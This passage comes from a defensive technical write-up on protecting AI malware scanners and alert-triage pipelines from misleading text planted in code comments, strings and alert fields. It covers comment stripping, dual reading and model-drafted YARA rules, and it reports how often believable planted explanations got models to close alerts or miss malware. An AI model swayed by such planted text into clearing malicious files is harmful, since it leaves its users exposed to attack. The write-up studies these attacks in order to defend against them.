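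The experiment also did not measure false positives, because all 35 files were malicious. A model that distrusts a program's description of itself might become suspicious of real security products, which do contain such descriptions. Even without the warning, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 classified none of these files as benign, so the warning may help newer models less.

Canale's results support the same conclusion. The triage prompt included an instruction to treat every field in an alert as untrusted data. Crude commands in those fields had almost no effect, but believable explanations still led Gemini 4 to close some alerts. In one test of 24 attacks whose alerts it had not already closed, an explanation written for the purpose succeeded in 17% of cases. When the pipeline also required high confidence and low risk before closing an alert, the rate fell to 8%.

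### Removing comments

Removing comments before a model reads the code prevents them from influencing it. Cloudflare recommends this and calls it "trivial but highly effective", but its report gives no test results for it. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in an unrelated paper also titled *ALIBI*, found that filtering comments beforehand protected AI code reviewers better than instructions did. However, they advise against removing all comments because comments also help models detect vulnerabilities.

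How much removing comments hurts detection seems to depend on the model. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) found that one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, detected 1,685 vulnerable functions in untampered code without comments, compared with 1,552 when the comments were left in. Some of that increase may have come from the model flagging more functions in general, whether or not they were vulnerable.

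Both papers concern accidental or planted bugs in code, where an honest comment can explain what the programmer intended. Comments are less useful for detecting malware, because a malware author has no reason to describe the code honestly. Comments may still help a model recognise a harmless package, for example by explaining why it needs an installation script. But an attacker can write the same explanation, so the model shouldn't rely on it to clear a package.

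The experiment by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggests that a package scanner can remove comments with little loss of accuracy. Their program strips all comments, undoes common forms of obfuscation, removes code that appears irrelevant and shortens long values. When the scanners read the resulting file, the share of malware they missed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points, and false positives rose by at most 0.3 points. The program made several changes at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of removing comments.

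Removing comments doesn't affect text elsewhere, such as the string in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2 or the text in Gaslight's compiled code. The program by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues partly deals with strings by keeping only the beginning and end of long ones and noting how many characters it removed. It keeps the first 48 characters of long web addresses because the site's name may matter to the verdict. It also keeps the original code when it can't safely determine which parts are relevant.

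Removing the comment from `_index.js` would still leave a file too large for many models. The program by Noirot Ferrand and colleagues might help, since it can decode shifted character arrays and decrypt AES-encrypted content when it can find the key. The researchers don't report testing it on Hades itself.

### Reading both versions

A pipeline can also send the model both the original file and the version without comments, and hold the file if the model judges either one malicious. The model can then still use the comments when they help, but a false claim in them can't overrule a malicious verdict on the version without comments.

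A difference between the two answers is useful evidence. If the model calls the file malicious without its comments and benign with them, the comments have probably misled it. If a safety filter blocks only the original, the comments probably triggered it. If both versions are refused, that suggests the malware itself or the operator's own prompt is responsible.

One disagreement between the two readings isn't proof, because some models give different answers to the same question. In Canale's tests, the smaller Gemini model repeated all 169 of its verdicts, but Gemini 4 did not always repeat its own. Repeating both readings would make the comparison more reliable but cost more.

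Reading every file twice roughly doubles the computation the model needs and can only add false alarms. For most files, it seems better to base the verdict on the version without comments and run a lightweight conventional check on the comments. The pipeline can save the second reading for files whose comments are unusually long or appear to address an AI tool. The check will miss some well-written text, but that text still can't reach the model through the version without comments.

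### Detection rules written by a model

A model can also write rules for the conventional layer. *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model* (2025) describes RuleLLM, which generates YARA and Semgrep rules from the code and metadata of malicious packages. The model first drafts rules for small pieces of a package, then reviews and merges them. Finally, software tries to compile each rule, and the model uses any error messages to repair it.

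A finished rule gives the same result on the same file every time, and it doesn't interpret the meaning of text in the file. But the model wrote the rule after reading a malicious file, and text in that file may have influenced it. A model misled by a false explanation could leave out the most important code because it seemed legitimate. It could also base the rule on the model-directed text, which the next attacker can easily reword or delete. The compiler would accept both rules because it checks only their syntax.

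A rule drafted by a model is therefore not fully independent of AI triage. If the same model also triages the files, the same error can affect both layers. A defender can reduce this risk by removing comments before the model drafts a rule, and by testing the rule on other samples of the malware and on a large set of harmless files. The tests should also include copies of the malware with the model-directed text removed, because a rule that fails to match them depends on that text rather than on the malware itself.
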